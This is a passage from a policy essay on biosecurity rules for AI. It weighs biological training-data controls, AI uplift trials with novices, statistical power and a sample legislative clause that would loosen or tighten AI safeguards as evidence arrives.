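| National Academies strategy | Two federal agencies | New data or capabilities pass a threshold | No deadline | Nothing |
| Air pollution standards | EPA | New science on health effects | Every five years | The old standard stays; a court can order a review |
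| Article 5.7 | The restricting country | Enough evidence to assess the risk | A "reasonable period" | The restriction stays until another country wins a case |

The last two designs can loosen a rule, while the two written for AI contain no term for doing so.

### Controls on biological training data

Several researchers now want to restrict the data that developers use to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Level 4, the highest, covers data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than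 natural strains. Users of Level 1 data would accept logging and limits on downloads. At Levels 3 and 4, approved scientists would work inside a secure computing system and could take out only results that its operators had checked.

The proposal has some experimental support. Developers who left viral data out of two large biological models found that the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some researchers who co-wrote the proposal trained one of these models, Evo 2, further on viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

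Bloomfield and colleagues propose three terms that could loosen the controls. Policymakers should lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Researchers should get decisions on a guaranteed timeline, with a right of appeal to a neutral body. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would create, should revisit the details "regularly". The proposal gives no review interval, no expiry date, and no finding that would move a type of data to a lower level.

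Such a finding would be fairly easy to specify. The Board could have developers train two otherwise identical models, one with the disputed data and one without. If the first were no better at predicting dangerous traits, the data would drop a level. The authors call for experiments of this kind to check their categories, and the experiments require no live viruses or human volunteers. But the result might not hold for later types of model, and the Board could not restrict the data again once they were public. The exemption for outbreaks has the same weakness, since anyone could keep a copy of the data after the outbreak ended.

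The National Academies study argues that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. That objection applies less to the five-level plan, which covers only new data and leaves most of it unrestricted. Level 1 is still very broad, and would be the natural place to start testing whether the restrictions are necessary.

### Rules that can only become more permissive

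Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with built-in processors that enforce agreed limits on what the chips may do. Under one design, these limits could be loosened but never tightened. They call this a ratchet, although a regulatory ratchet only tightens rules. Chip owners could accept the first set of limits without fearing that a later update would impose abusive ones. They think the design could suit the period after a major AI incident, when governments might ban all large computing jobs and then permit particular kinds as they proved safe.

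Under one-way loosening, officials cannot add a restriction when new evidence shows they need one. Owners could also refuse updates that repair security flaws. In biology, these drawbacks would usually outweigh the benefits. An official who had relaxed a rule because of the National Academies study in March 2025 could not have tightened it again after the Evo experiments that September. One-way loosening is acceptable only if the first rule is very strict and each step is small enough that a mistake would do little harm.

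### What evidence could justify a rollback

Since years without an attack say little about whether a rule is needed, a trigger for loosening has to rest on direct tests. The best available test of whether AI helps novices is the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind AI chatbots.)

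From June to August 2025, 153 people with little lab experience worked in a Massachusetts lab for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

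Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly range from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling.

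An official might read the main result as proof that AI does not help, but the trial was too small to support this. Suppose AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The trial had less than a quarter of that number. Even the one-sided test the researchers used, which can detect only an improvement, would need about 250 people per group. They had planned for far more successes, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

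Ruling out a doubling takes an even larger trial than detecting one. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, researchers would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval fell below 2, the value for a doubling. With the same number of sessions, that would take up to 144,000 hours of paid participation. If they chose tasks that 30% of novices could complete unaided, about 76 people per group would be enough, which is the size of the trial they ran. Success at easier tasks is less direct evidence that someone could build a virus, but a clear result on part of the work may be more useful than an inconclusive trial of the whole process.

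The result also dates quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and developers had released more by the time the findings appeared in February 2026. Novices may also get better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case and conclude that policy has to adapt as researchers repeat such tests.

Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without it. Those with AI did no better on one set of long virology questions. The two studies are compatible, because knowing the right answer is only part of doing the experiment. But if a trigger doesn't specify which kind of test counts, each side could cite the study it prefers.

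Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment offers a sensible way to combine computer tests with laboratory trials. An AI model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the harder real task, so a poor score on computer tests is good evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. Leading models now do well on many of these tests, so evidence for loosening the rules will have to come mainly from laboratory trials.

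A rule could also become unnecessary if another safeguard improves. Karnofsky notes that strict enough control of materials such as synthetic DNA might make a weapon infeasible even with expert advice. If suppliers reliably caught disguised test orders, including orders split among several companies, the case for blocking some AI answers would weaken. As with the airport scanners, relaxing the rule would be only as safe as the screening that replaced it.

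### The cost of false reassurance

The ten-period example from the beginning can show what a poor test costs. In that example a feared risk has a 10% chance of being real, *q* is the chance that authorities lift a needless rule, and having no rule at all costs 100. Now let *r* be the chance that they wrongly lift a rule that is still needed. Lifting a needed rule adds a net loss of 820, and the rule is needed in one case out of ten, so the expected cost becomes

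38 + 162(1 − *q*) + 82*r*.

Each 10 points of *r* therefore adds 8.2 to the expected cost, while each 10 points of *q* saves 16.2.

Suppose officials promised to lift a rule whenever a trial like the one in Massachusetts found no significant benefit from AI, and suppose the danger is real if AI doubles novices' odds of completing the core sequence. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, so *r* would be 0.64. If AI made no difference, officials would correctly lift the rule about 95% of the time. The expected loss would be 38 + 8.1 + 52.5 = 98.6, barely less than with no rule. With 80% power, *r* would fall to 0.2 and the expected loss to 62.5. Most of the trigger's benefit therefore depends on the size of the trial, which the people drafting a rule might easily leave to someone else.

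### Objections to evidence triggers

Whoever runs a test can influence its result. A developer that wanted a rule lifted could pay for a trial with tasks so hard that almost nobody finished them, then report that AI made no significant difference. It could also let participants use the model badly. Even in an honest trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Someone who wanted to keep the rule could choose quiz questions whose answers the model had memorised.

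Publishing the plan before a trial starts makes such tricks harder. Hong and colleagues did this, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. That is reasonable for a scientific study, but a trial whose result automatically changes a rule should be more independent of the companies the rule affects.

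A second worry is that published triggers help attackers, since a detailed test shows which laboratory steps officials consider hardest. Officials can reduce this risk by using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms and keeping the exact tasks secret. They should still publish the threshold and what happens when it is met. Otherwise, an agency could move the threshold whenever a result was inconvenient, and nobody outside would know.

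AI capabilities may also change faster than any review schedule. EPA has struggled to review its standards every five years, and the federal gain-of-function policy allows four years between reviews. Annual reviews would be better but could still miss several generations of models. Each new model could instead trigger a review, as each crash does in aviation. The full rule would apply to a new model until a quick test showed it was no more capable than one that had already passed a laboratory trial. Most new models would probably fail that test, so scientists might get easier access only to older models. That would still help biologists who need a reliable answer more than the newest system.

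The fourth objection, that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, has no good answer. People who download the weights can also train the model further, as the Evo 2 experiment showed, so a test of the original version may understate what later versions can do. A trigger that works in both directions therefore suits only models that the company hosts on its own computers. Permission to publish weights should require separate and much stronger evidence.

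### A specimen clause

Suppose a law requires AI companies to block detailed help with growing and assembling viruses for any user they have not vetted. The following clause, with illustrative numbers, would tie that rule to evidence.

1. Before the rule takes effect, the reviewer shall measure how many novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with the internet alone and with the leading AI models. It shall also measure how many legitimate biology requests the companies refuse.
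2. The reviewer shall be a public laboratory that does not enforce the rule and takes no money from AI companies. It shall choose the tasks, keep their details secret, and publish its methods and results.
3. The reviewer shall repeat the trial with current models, without their safeguards, and report within 12 months of the start of the rule and every 12 months after that.
4. If the 95% interval for the effect of AI on success lies wholly below 2, the agency shall let companies give all users the kind of help that the trial tested. This permission covers only hosted models that are no more capable than those in the trial.
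5. If the interval lies wholly above 2, the agency shall withdraw any such permission and extend the block to vetted users who lack biosafety approval for the work.
6. If the agency has not acted within 60 days of a report under paragraph 4, or 7 days of a report under paragraph 5, the change takes effect without it.
7. If the reviewer does not report on time, the rule stays as it is, and any company or user it restricts may ask a court to order the report.

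The pooled result of the 2025 trial would have left this rule unchanged, because its interval, 0.74 to 2.62, included the threshold of 2. That threshold is a judgement, and a ratio ignores the starting chance of success. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance matters far less than doubling a one-in-ten chance, so legislators might add a limit on the share of novices who complete the whole sequence.

Paragraph 6 deals with an agency that accepts a finding but does nothing about it, as CDC did when it agreed that the botulism bacteria did not belong in Tier 1 but kept them there. Because the triggers would be part of the original rule, the agency probably would not need a new rulemaking each time one applied. The deadline for tightening is shorter because lacking a needed safeguard does more harm than keeping an unneeded one.

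The default in paragraph 7 is harder to choose, because without a report nobody knows whether the rule is still needed. In the ten-period example, wrongly lifting a rule causes a loss of 820 and wrongly keeping one causes a loss of 180, so keeping it is the better default if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 180/1,000, or 18%. Those losses are invented, but Anthropic judged that its 2026 models had reached its threshold for known biological weapons, which is a reason to put the chance fairly high for leading models. For a rule with less evidence behind it, such as the restrictions on level 1 data, letting it lapse might be the better default.

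The right to go to court would help only if the reviewer had the means to do the review. The National Academies used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, until their core funding from NIH ended in 1995. After that, according to McCray and colleagues, they reviewed the standards only when they could find enough sponsors. So Congress would need to set aside money for several years of trials when it passed the rule.
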